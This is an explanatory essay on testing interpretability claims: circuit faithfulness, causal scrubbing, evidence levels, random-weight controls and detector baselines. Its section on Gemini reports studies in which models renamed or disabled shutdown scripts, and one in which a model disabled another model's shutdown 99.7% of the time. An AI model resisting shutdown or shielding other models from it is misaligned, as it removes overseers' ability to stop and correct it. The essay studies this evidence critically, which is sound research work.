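The same formula can measure a simpler kind of completeness than Wang's. Researchers ablate the circuit and compute F for the rest of the model. If the circuit is perfect, it has a faithfulness of 1 and the rest of the model scores 0. In the model with two identical circuits, this test would show that one circuit is incomplete, because the model would still score close to 1 after that circuit was removed. The test would miss some failures that a search through subsets can find.

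People should be careful about reading F as the percentage of a mechanism explained, because it can exceed 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with F = 3.48 for sentences that tempt the reader into a wrong first interpretation. A circuit can outscore the full model if it omits components that work against the measured answer, such as the ones missing from Wang's naive circuit. Such components belong in a description of what the network does, though not in a description of only its best-performing parts.

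*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, therefore uses two scores. If C_k is the circuit that a method builds from a proportion k of the model's connections, they are

CPR = ∫₀¹ F(C_k) dk  and  CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − F(C_k)| dk

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the average of F over all sizes, and it rewards finding components that help. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is the average distance of F from 1, so it penalises a circuit for doing much better than the model as well as for doing much worse. CMD is more relevant for a description.

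Both scores depend on how researchers ablate. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what value to substitute, and which token positions to ablate. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. When they varied the choices on published circuits, including the indirect-object circuit, the scores often changed significantly.

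The reason is that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation that tests it, as Miller and colleagues put it. Wang and colleagues took their averages from sentences with three different names. Averages from the original sentences would have contained the information that one name occurs twice, which would have given the circuit part of the solution. A score of 0.83 therefore means little unless the researchers also report the ablation.

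### Interchange interventions

A circuit score measures only behavioural faithfulness. Researchers can also test the intermediate steps by writing their description as a small algorithm and checking whether the network responds to changes as the algorithm would.

For the recognition example, the algorithm has one intermediate variable, "recognised", with the values yes and no. If the value is yes, it attempts an answer, and if the value is no, it outputs "I don't know". The researchers claim that the reading along their direction plays the part of this variable. An interchange intervention tests this as follows:

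1. Choose a base input, such as a question about an invented person, and a source input, such as one about Michael Jordan.
2. Run the network on both, but in the base run replace the reading along the direction with the reading from the source run.
3. Make the same replacement in the algorithm. Here "recognised" changes from no to yes, so the algorithm attempts an answer.
4. Check whether the network does the same.

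Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the two agree on 340 of 400 swaps, the accuracy is 85%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) used an early version of this measure, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines it formally.

That figure also needs to be compared with the score of a direction that has no effect. If the base and source agree about "recognised" in half of the pairs, the algorithm predicts no change for those pairs, so such a direction would score about 50%. If the source is always the same as the base, the measure is just ordinary accuracy and gives no evidence about the inside of the network. The pairs also have to separate rival descriptions. Swaps between Michael Jordan and a fictitious person with a strange name would give the same result whether the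 direction carried recognition or the rarity of the spelling, but swaps between a celebrity with an unusual name and an unknown John Smith would distinguish the two.

Another difficulty is finding the components of the network that match each variable, which originally took a laborious search in *Causal Abstraction* and related work. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method that learns the matching directions by gradient descent, the same kind of step-by-step optimisation that trains networks. In one case the method reached 100% accuracy. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied it to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters.

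*Inducing Causal Structure* presents this type of analysis as finding out how a network actually achieves its behaviour, rather than how it might. Lin and Liu are more doubtful, because an optimiser searching for high accuracy may find a spurious match. It helps to search with some pairs and test with others, and to run the same search on a network with random weights.

### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions check the parts of a network that correspond to variables in a proposed algorithm. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* also checks the claim that nothing else matters. Researchers state which parts of the network correspond to which steps of their explanation, and a procedure then replaces activations in every way that the explanation implies is harmless. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

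Suppose a network receives three numbers and outputs whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, one part of the network checks only whether the first number is greater than 3. That part should give equivalent results for an input that begins with 5 and one that begins with 8, so the procedure can swap that part's activations between the two inputs. It can also replace activations that carry only the third number with those from any other input. The procedure makes as many of these replacements as it can at once, working back from the output to the input.

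In the recognition example, scrubbing would swap readings among recognised people. If the direction tracked spelling instead, giving Michael Jordan the reading of a celebrity with an unusual name would make the model decline to answer, and the hypothesis would fail.

Redwood Research prefers resampling to zero or mean ablation because the claim being tested is about the model as it is. Researchers who call a component unimportant usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, rather than that the network would work without it. Resampling replaces the component's value with one from a random input, which removes that information and keeps everything else about the component.

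Scrubbing still lets some false explanations through, as Redwood Research acknowledges. It tests whether the explanation and the network treat the same inputs as equivalent, which is weaker than testing whether they compute the same thing. A vague explanation also passes easily. Someone who claims only that everything in the network matters has ruled out nearly every swap, so the network will perform as well as before. The number of paths from input to output grows exponentially with the number of layers, which Miller and colleagues say often makes testing every path separately intractable.

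Geiger (2025) describes patching, scrubbing, circuit analysis and steering in a common causal language. This makes the methods easier to compare, but researchers still have to decide how strong a claim each result supports.

### Matching claims to levels of evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

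- At the associational level, researchers ask whether certain activations correlate with refusal. A positive answer permits them to say that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal.
- At the interventional level, they ask whether changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. They may then say that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions they tested. They may not say that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that it will work on new attempts to trick the model.
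- At the counterfactual level, they ask about a particular prompt on which the model complied, and what change in its activations would have made it refuse. The answer applies to that run, and extending it to other inputs requires a further model of what stays fixed.

Evidence from a lower level does not justify a claim at a higher one. For example, steering with a vector shows that the vector can control a behaviour. Joshi and colleagues think that "the model represents honesty" is a stronger claim, because it means that the vector corresponds to a variable the model uses in its own computation.

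The border between the interventional and counterfactual levels is less clear for networks than in medicine. A doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it, but researchers can run the same prompt again with one activation changed. However, they cannot directly observe whether that change amounts to the model "not recognising the name" and nothing more. This may be why Joshi and colleagues place interchange interventions at the interventional level in one list and at the counterfactual level in another.

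They also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, comparing the level of each method with the level that the wording suggested. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording was stronger than the evidence. Usually, researchers had run an intervention and described the result with phrases like "the circuit". In about one claim in eight, the wording was two levels above the method, typically because a probe result was described with a word like "encodes". Overstatement was about as common in the body of papers as in abstracts, so lack of space does not explain it.

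The exact percentage is not very reliable. Language models labelled the claims, with some human checking, and when seven models did this with identical instructions, the share labelled as overstated ranged from 34% to 66%. The result also depends heavily on how one reads ordinary words such as "encodes", which the study counts as a counterfactual claim but Joshi and colleagues list as associational in their checklist for researchers. They caution that the study measures how readers could understand the wording, and that a finding may be sound even when its wording is too strong.

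### Undisclosed assumptions

Lin and Liu argue that even evidence at the right level depends on identification assumptions, which are conditions that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from an experiment. In activation patching, researchers assume that the patch does not activate a dormant route, that the circuit contains all the routes that matter, and that the score captures the behaviour of interest. A high faithfulness score does not show that these assumptions hold. Lin and Liu want researchers to state them, as economists do when they claim that a policy had an effect.

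They audited ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. One coder asked four questions of each:

| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and name its basis? | None named a basis; 2 made explicit causal claims and 8 implicit ones |
| Does the main text state the identification assumptions? | None had a section for them; 6 discussed them partly and 4 not at all |
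| Do the researchers test what would prove the claim wrong? | None did fully; 3 did a partial sensitivity analysis and 7 did neither |
| Do they use a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separately stating assumptions? | 5 did, 3 did partly and 2 did not |

The two papers that separated scores from assumptions were both about how the scores can mislead. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts are weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

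At least one coding is also questionable. The audit records no test of falsifiability for the indirect-object paper, but Wang and colleagues searched for parts of the circuit that would prove it incomplete, found them, and reported the result. They did not list "the circuit contains every route" as a numbered assumption, but testing it and reporting that it failed is more valuable than listing it.

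In a follow-up, two human coders again found no dedicated sections on assumptions in 30 papers, but they saw only abstracts and basic details, so they were unlikely to find any. They judged that 19 to 26 of the papers used scores in place of assumptions, depending on how disagreements were settled. The best support for the audit is therefore the argument behind it and cases like Makelov's, in which an unstated assumption turned out to be false.

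Lin and Liu propose that researchers state in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, number the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. The ablation in the recognition example assumes, among other things, that removing the direction changes nothing else the model needs in order to decline. Removing the direction in other ways would be a reasonable way to start testing this assumption.

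### Necessary, readable and repairable, but not transferable

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested whether several kinds of evidence can agree and still mislead. He studied attention heads in three language models of seven or eight billion parameters, on short problems about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. He asked whether removing a head damages the behaviour, whether a probe can read the task from the head's activations, whether restoring the original activations in the same prompt after removal recovers the behaviour, and whether moving the activations to another prompt transfers the computation.

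For problems that involve adding or subtracting times, the evidence about one set of attention heads in the model Qwen did well on the first three questions. Removing the set made the right answer about 6.5 times less likely on average, and harmed performance on other kinds of problem much less. Probes could read information about the task from the heads Quirke selected. Restoring the leading head's activations while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Given this evidence, many researchers would be willing to say that this head causes the model to add.

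Quirke then moved the head's activations from an addition problem into a matching subtraction problem, and the log probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. It rose by 1.338 when he used activations from another subtraction problem instead. The patch had carried over something general about the prompt, and there was no sign that it had carried "add" in particular.

None of the heads Quirke tested this way transferred a computation cleanly. The full test covered roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type. To check that the test could detect a transfer, he injected a direction already known to carry a task into a prompt that left the task open, and the success rate rose from 27% to 80%. But the same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified a different task, which is closer to the situation he was testing in the heads. In a small model he trained,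 a similar override worked in one of three training runs, and no suitable signal had formed in the other two. So the heads may lack a transferable instruction, or the test may be unable to move one. He does not rule out such an instruction elsewhere in the models.

These results count against the claim that a head stores an operation the model could reuse anywhere. The model still needs the heads for these problems, and it needs some of them while reading the prompt. A description has to pass the transfer test only if it implies reuse. "This direction encodes recognition" does imply it, because a model that recognises somebody should do so whatever the question is about. The team in the invented example should therefore move the reading between questions with different wording, and compare the effect with that of moving a reading between two equally familiar names.

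### Lessons from neuroscience

Hu and colleagues argue that neuroscientists have met most of these problems before, and they draw principles from that history. What researchers see depends partly on how they measure it. They should treat their choice of object, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis, since the same information may be spread across many units. They should distinguish information that is present from information the network uses, and a component's relevance from its role. After finding the roles, they still need to work out how the components depend on each other. Finally, they should look for what stays the same across conditions or across separately trained networks, and start again if this suggests they chose the wrong object.

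The principle about dependence adds most to the methods above. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, activity in both halves of its brain predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both halves, activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Each half could evidently maintain the plan and restore it to the other, which neither experiment would have shown alone. Wang's backup heads need to be studied the same way, because removing heads one at a time would not have revealed them.

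Hu and colleagues offer the principles as a guide to reasoning and have not tested whether researchers who follow them make fewer mistakes. They also sensibly do not expect one study to answer every question. A paper can stop at any stage as long as it claims only what the evidence up to that stage supports.

### What each level of evidence permits researchers to say

The wording below applies vocabulary from Joshi and colleagues and distinctions from Quirke to the recognition example. Later items generally need more evidence, though passing one test does not guarantee passing the one before it.

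1. After finding a correlation that holds on new names and beats random labels, researchers can say that the reading "predicts" recognition, or that recognition "is decodable from" this layer.
2. After an ablation with suitable controls, they can say that the model's "I don't know" "depends on" the direction for invented names. If they call the direction "necessary", they should add "under this ablation", since another method might leave a backup working.
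3. After patching in both directions, they can say that the direction "mediates" the decision to answer, and that changing it "is sufficient" to make the model try, in the prompts they tested.
4. If a set of components is faithful, complete and minimal, they can call it "a circuit for declining to answer" and give its score and the type of ablation. "The circuit" requires a serious search for alternatives.
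5. If interchange interventions succeed on pairs that separate the rival descriptions, they can say that the direction "acts as the variable 'recognised'" in a stated proportion of swaps. If a specific hypothesis also survives causal scrubbing, they can say that the algorithm "accounts for" the behaviour on that data.
6. If the effect transfers to differently worded questions and exceeds the matched controls, they can say that the direction "carries a reusable signal".
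7. "The direction encodes recognition" needs several of these results to agree, including the swaps that would expose a direction for rare spellings. The researchers should also name the model, the layer and the kinds of names they tested. With only a correlation and an ablation, the invented team should use the wording in the second item.

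## What should a description predict, and which controls should it pass?

The team in the invented example found its direction by searching for one that gives high readings for recognised people and low readings for unrecognised ones. If the team then reports such readings for the same people, it shows only that the search worked. A direction for rare spellings, or for the endings that a name generator favours, might fit the same names equally well.

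How much an observation supports one description over a rival depends on how likely the observation would be under each. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × P(observation if recognition) / P(observation if spelling)

Suppose the team is testing whether a direction encodes recognition or tracks spelling. Michael Jordan's name is both famous and ordinary, so a high reading might be 95% likely under either description. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the odds wouldn't change. For an unknown John Smith, a low reading might be 90% likely if the direction encodes recognition and 10% likely if it tracks spelling. The ratio would then be 9, so a low reading would move even odds to 9 to 1 in favor of recognition.

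The team has to say beforehand which reading it expects. Otherwise, if the reading for John Smith came out high, the team could suggest that the model had associated the name with some famous John Smith. If the team would have accepted either a high or a low reading, neither can support its description. The team should also fix the layer, the threshold and the score in advance so that it can't try several combinations and report the one that worked.

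The test also needs new cases. Held-out names from the same generator were not used to find the direction, but they still have the endings that the generator produces most often. Real people's names would be better, as would a question with different wording or an intervention the team has not tried.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, measured how often choosing and testing on the same prompts produces a false positive. In each of six small language models, they scored at least a hundred small sets of attention heads on the same prompts and checked whether the best score cleared a threshold. They set the threshold half a percentage point above the best set's true success rate, so no set truly cleared it. Some set appeared to clear it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The highest of many noisy scores is usually high partly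 by luck, and measuring how much requires testing the chosen set on fresh prompts.

### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too much on intuition. One of their case studies was the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to the network's output. They encouraged researchers to turn their intuitions into hypotheses that a test could refute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and make falsifiability part of their definition of mechanistic interpretability.

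Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask for three properties:

- A claim is **falsifiable** if targeted tests or interventions could in principle prove it wrong.
- It is **reproducible** if researchers find the same mechanism on repeated runs, and the interpretation still holds on inputs unlike the original ones.
- It is **predictive** if it gives testable expectations about what should happen under specified conditions.

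This section uses "prediction" in its scientific sense. In machine learning, any output of a model is a prediction, including each label a probe assigns to a name. A scientific prediction would be that the probe will label real names as accurately as invented ones. If it didn't, that would be evidence against the description.

Lee and colleagues show with an example why reproducibility is not enough. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to give the doctor a gender, and it chooses the masculine. Researchers find a neuron that causes this choice. If every doctor in their data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could be responding to either gender or profession. Both descriptions will fit any number of similar sentences, but only the second means that the model infers gender from profession. Sentences about female doctors and male nurses would distinguish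 the two descriptions.

A prediction also has to be specific. Researchers might say that a model's features for gender and profession are "entangled", so the model will make mistakes on unusual combinations. Lee and colleagues point out that entanglement could mean a small angle between two groups of directions or a small distance between two clouds of activations, and that the two measures lead to different predictions about where the model will fail. Researchers have to choose a measure before anyone can test the claim.

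In their assessment, none of four families of methods meets all three criteria. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two, partly because a refusal feature found on chat-formatted text failed to generalise to ordinary web text. Probes pass on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two. Concept bottleneck models, which are trained to base their decisions on labelled concepts, are falsifiable but not predictive. Attention maps fail all three.

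These grades have no scoring rule, and the criteria suit individual claims better than whole families of methods. A researcher using the same probe could claim that an unknown John Smith will get a low reading, which is easy to refute, or that a layer "has something to do with" recognition, which is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues also call interpretability that lacks the three properties "descriptive rather than evaluative". If descriptions and tools have separate standards, this wording sets too low a standard for descriptions, which need all three properties to be credible.

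### Why did Gemini resist being shut down?

In 2025, the AI safety group Palisade Research reported that some language models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. One explanation is that these models value their own survival. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested a more ordinary explanation, mostly on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The team told Gemini to work through maths problems by repeatedly running a command that fetched the next one. On the third request, Gemini received a warning that the next request would shut the machine down, so it had to choose between obeying the shutdown and submitting its answers. The team counted it as complying only if it made the next request immediately. Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs by this strict rule, although many of its other actions were fairly harmless, such as trying to submit early or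 save its results. When the team told it in advance to allow a shutdown, compliance rose to 84%. In the remaining runs, Gemini sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or make the script impossible to execute.

The researchers then read the reasoning that Gemini had written just after the warning. Whenever it failed to comply in this second version, it had written that it needed to finish its main task or avoid losing progress. This suggested that conflicting instructions were the cause. If so, Gemini should comply when the prompt is clearer, and also in an experiment with no conflict.

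| Condition (1,000 runs each) | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that Gemini will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate under that exact prompt is probably below 0.3%. But the researchers had revised the prompt after seeing Gemini sometimes stop without making the request, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. They added an instruction to keep making requests. To check that they had not fitted the prompt to Gemini's habits, they gave the same wording to two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. Both complied in all 500 runs. This is better evidence than the Gemini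 result because the prompt was already written and had not been adjusted to these models.

Palisade Research also tried clearer prompts and still saw some resistance. Google DeepMind ran those prompts in its own setup and confirmed that they worked less well than its own prompts. It takes this as further evidence that the models are sensitive to wording, which is fair, since both groups saw compliance rise considerably. But unless people say beforehand what counts as clear, they can explain every failure by saying that the prompt was not clear enough, and no prompt could refute the hypothesis.

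The results count against a strong drive to survive, which should have appeared when the model expected to be wiped. They cannot exclude a weak drive that clear instructions override. A reader commenting on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* proposed a rival explanation, in which the models see that avoiding shutdown helps with their task but do not find this reason strong enough to disobey an explicit order. This explanation fits every row of the table, including the last, where the model has finished its task and no longer gains anything by staying on. One of the researchers replied that the prompt changes were meant to find what had a large effect in this setup, and that the setup gives little evidence about whether a weaker motive exists.

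The result also may not extend to other models or situations. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz gave the later Gemini 3 Flash a chance to protect another model it had a good history with. It disabled the other model's shutdown mechanism 99.7% of the time, though the prompt did not mention the importance of finishing a task. Protecting another model is a different behaviour, so this does not refute the explanation of the 2025 runs, but it would be a mistake to treat unclear priorities as the explanation for resistance in general.

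The researchers needed only to read text and change prompts to answer their question, and they did not look at activations. They would have needed a task baseline only if they had recommended the clarified prompt as a way to keep AI agents under control, and they explicitly do not claim that the prompt is generally robust.

### What it means to certify a claim about a circuit

He and colleagues went further and predicted beforehand how much evidence each claim would need. Most of their claims have the form "at most k attention heads are enough". They test a set of heads with interchange interventions, swapping in activations from a prompt with a different answer and recording whether the model switches to that answer. The set is enough if its success rate μ is above a threshold τ, such as 0.9.

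They call a claim certified when a statistical rule accepts it after a series of such swaps. The rule accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time, however long the experiment runs. Researchers can therefore check after every swap and stop once they have enough evidence, which would invalidate an ordinary significance test.

The number of swaps depends on how easily an experiment could tell the network apart from one in which the claim is false. When there is one candidate set, the average number needed is at least

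N = ln(1/0.05) / D, where D = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

For τ = 0.9 and a true success rate of 0.94, D is about 0.0102 and N is about 293. If the true rate is 0.91, the gap is a quarter of the size and N is about 5,230, roughly 18 times as many swaps. In a small network where He and colleagues knew the exact answers, their rule typically took 1,280 swaps for a gap of four points and 22,500 for a gap of one.

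If the experiment cannot distinguish the two networks, D is zero and no amount of data will help. One example is a pair of tiny networks, one with loops and one without, whose outputs follow the same probabilities for every input after a certain delay. Watching those outputs would never reveal which network was which, but recording a single internal unit would give odds of about 20 to 1 after 17 trials.

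They then audited seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on up to three tasks: finding an indirect object, recalling a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they searched for promising sets of heads and estimated the success rates in a pilot. Before testing on newly drawn prompts, they recorded the claims, the candidate sets and the expected number of swaps in a file. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and about 45,000 swaps each. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of swaps fell within a range that was supposed to contain it 80% of the time, so the predictions were good, though the ranges were slightly wider than necessary.

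The 220 out of 223 result does not mean that 99% of published circuits are real, because He and colleagues registered only claims that the pilot already supported, with a best estimated success rate at least 0.2 points above the threshold. They registered 224 claims and ran only those they expected to be within their budget, which probably explains the missing one. They kept the registration in their own file and ran each audit once. The 5% limit applies to each claim separately, so a few certificates could be wrong, although every certified set also cleared its threshold on a further sample of prompts.

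A certificate protects against luck in the choice of prompts, but not against a bad experiment. If a swap activates a route that is normally dormant in the network, more swaps will only give a more precise estimate of a misleading number. A certificate also doesn't show what the heads compute. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, three heads are enough at a threshold of 0.9, whereas Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26. These results are compatible because the three heads only have to carry the answer at the last token, while Wang and colleagues were trying to describe how the model arrives at it.

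The audit of refusals has a similar limit. In five models, He and colleagues certified that removing a single direction stops most refusals of harmful requests. Refusal rates fell from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. But a response counted as a refusal only if its first 12 tokens contained a refusal phrase, so nonsense would also have counted as a non-refusal.

At a threshold of 0.95, five language models that differed only in their random seed needed either two or three heads for the same task, though all were about 99% accurate or better. The circuit size found in one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for others with the same architecture and training recipe. Showing that a model needs exactly three heads is also much harder than showing that three are enough, because researchers must rule out every smaller set, which took up to about 300,000 swaps for a single model.

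### What should disappear in a control

A control tests a prediction that a result will go away, for example when researchers repeat the analysis on a network with random weights.

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) made this test well known in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones and made the saliency maps again. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Some popular methods gave very similar maps either way, and the paper compared these methods to edge detectors, which outline the objects in a picture without any classifier. The maps had looked convincing because people expect a good explanation to follow the outline of the object. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes, introduced a year later, randomise only the labels.

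Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-weights test to sparse autoencoders, which researchers often judge by automated interpretability scores. To score a feature, a language model reads passages in which the feature is active and writes an explanation of it. A language model then uses the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activate the feature. The feature gets a high score if these judgments are usually correct.

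Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and scored 100 features from each autoencoder. They compared five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a copy with all its weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size;
- a copy with random weights except for the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the input, and the corresponding weights at the output;
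- the model as it was before training began;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so that no token looked the same twice.

The model that received noise scored close to chance, as it should. But at the largest model size, the scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained one. The scores were less similar in small models, and earlier researchers had found that they distinguished trained one-layer networks from random ones. Another group had found that autoencoders recovered much more structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. So the test does not always fail, but in many settings a high score is no evidence that the model learned the feature.

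A likely reason is that a random network still preserves much of the information about its input. If every occurrence of "Tuesday" starts with the same embedding, random weights will still produce a pattern that an autoencoder can detect. The explanation "active on the word Tuesday" will then be correct and score highly, although the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays. Heap and colleagues found some support for this by measuring how many different tokens activate each feature. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. Researchers who want to show that a feature is learned could therefore report this measure beside the score.

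Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder. The partly random autoencoders came close to the normal ones on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), reading concepts from a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). They were somewhat worse at reproducing activations (0.79 against 0.85).

These autoencoders were only partly random. Some parts of each version still learned, and in one version the directions could move as long as their cosine similarity to the random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more, which left up to 36% of a direction's squared length free to change. Even so, the scores are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. In an experiment that supports this conclusion, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features,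 some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%.

Researchers can also use controls to choose better scores. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained autoencoders for an image model with an untrained autoencoder and with random activations. One existing score, MS, barely distinguished the three, and another, CKNNA, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. The paper's new scores were much lower for both controls than for the trained autoencoders. This makes the new scores more believable, though a score can pass these checks and still measure the wrong thing.

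Which control a description needs depends on the rival explanation. In the recognition example:

| What the team randomises | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The network's weights | The direction picks up something in the text of the names, such as the generator's favourite endings |
| The labels "recognised" and "unrecognised" | The probe is flexible enough to learn any division of the names |
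| The autoencoder's directions, if the team used one | Almost any set of directions would have scored as well |

None of these controls would reveal that a trained model has learned which spellings are rare and represents that instead of recognition. The direction would still vanish in a random network and the probe would still fail on random labels, as they would if the description were true. The team needs to test the prediction about John Smith to distinguish the two explanations.

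It could also count how often each name appears in a large collection of text. If the counts predict the readings better than recognition does, the description is in doubt. This resembles a task baseline because it compares the direction with something simple, but here the comparison is between two explanations of the readings. A paper that only describes a model doesn't need a task baseline, but it has to show that its description fits better than rival explanations and that its evidence would have looked different if the description were false.

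## What must a detection or steering method beat to count as useful?

The team in the invented example also claims that its direction can flag made-up answers. The team tests this on 1,000 answers about people, 100 made up and 900 right, and compares the direction with two task baselines. One is an ordinary linear probe, trained on the same model's activations to separate right answers from made-up ones. The other is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and flag the answers with low ratings.

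Each method needs a threshold. The researchers set all three so that each method flags 5% of the right answers, which means 45 false alarms. They then count how many made-up answers each method catches, and calculate its precision:

precision = made-up answers flagged / all answers flagged

| Method | Made-up answers caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition direction | 61 | 45 | 61/106 = 57.5% |
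| Asking for confidence | 66 | 45 | 66/111 = 59.5% |
| Linear probe | 72 | 45 | 72/117 = 61.5% |

Using the direction is much better than using no detector, since only 10% of all answers are made up. But a developer who wanted only one detector would choose the probe, so the claim that the direction is the better detector fails.

The direction may still encode recognition, as described. Suppose that 35 of the 39 made-up answers it missed are about people the model does recognise, such as a famous chemist whose date of birth it got wrong. The description predicts high readings for those answers, so they support it even though they count as errors when the direction is used as a warning. The probe did better because it was trained to use anything in the activations that correlates with a wrong answer, including things unrelated to recognition.

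With only 100 made-up answers, some of these differences could be luck. Whether they are depends on the answers where two methods disagree. Suppose the direction and asking disagree on 25 made-up answers, with asking right on 15 and the direction right on 10. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 42% of the time, so this split is weak evidence that asking is better. If the probe and the direction also disagree on 25, the split is 18 to 7, and equally good methods would produce one at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

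Precision also depends on how common made-up answers are. If 100 of 10,000 answers were made up, the same 5% false-positive rate would produce 495 false alarms, and the probe's precision would fall to 72/567, or 13%. Users might soon ignore a warning that is wrong about seven times out of eight.

### A fair comparison

The methods being compared should use the same data and labels. If the team trained its probe on 200 answers but used 5,000 names to find the direction, the probe might do worse because it had fewer examples. The team should choose thresholds and settings on data separate from the test answers, and test every method on the same answers.

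A comparison should also put equal effort into tuning each method. Kantamneni's team learned this from its own experiments with sparse autoencoders, which it had wanted to succeed. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that the autoencoders repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline, and then the improvement disappeared.

Some differences between methods are unavoidable, and the team should state them. The direction and the probe need access to activations, which most users of commercial chatbots do not have. Asking the model for its confidence needs only text, but the model must process an extra question for every answer. A linear probe on one layer of Gemma 2 2B needs 2,304 multiplications for each reading, which adds almost no computation if the model is already running.

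Finally, the test data should differ from the training data in the same ways that real inputs will. For the warning, the test could include questions about living people instead of historical ones, questions in another language, or users who insist on an answer.

The choice of score also matters. Many papers report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. AUC averages over all thresholds, but a user must choose one, and two detectors with the same AUC can catch very different numbers of made-up answers at 45 false alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a detector with an AUC of 0.998 that did not necessarily identify malicious content, and another model with an AUC of 0.94 whose interventions could make an AI agent less successful.

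### Sparse autoencoder probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues had some reason to expect sparse autoencoders to improve their probes. If an autoencoder has already separated the activations into meaningful concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should need less data and learn fewer accidental patterns.

The toolkit of ordinary methods contained five kinds of classifier, with ten settings tried for each. When there was plenty of balanced data, a practitioner who could also use autoencoder probes chose one for 14 of the 113 datasets, and did slightly worse on average than a practitioner limited to the ordinary methods. An extra option can worsen results because the practitioner sometimes chooses it after it scores well on the validation data by luck.

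The researchers then made the task harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one class as rare as 5%, or flipping up to half of the labels. The autoencoder probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. On eight datasets with shifted test data, they often did worse than logistic regression. One probe detected the phrase "living room" using a feature with an AUC of 0.99 in English. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. The shifted test therefore also showed that the feature represents something narrower than its description, living rooms.

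Anthropic researchers had earlier reported that autoencoder probes slightly outperformed a baseline. They had combined information from all the tokens of a prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues mainly tested probes on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the autoencoder probes all the tokens, on a sample of the datasets, those probes beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. They then built an ordinary probe that learns how much weight to give each token. Against a toolkit that included it, the autoencoder probes won only 8.7% of the time, so more than half of their apparent wins had come from comparing them with baselines that used only the last token.

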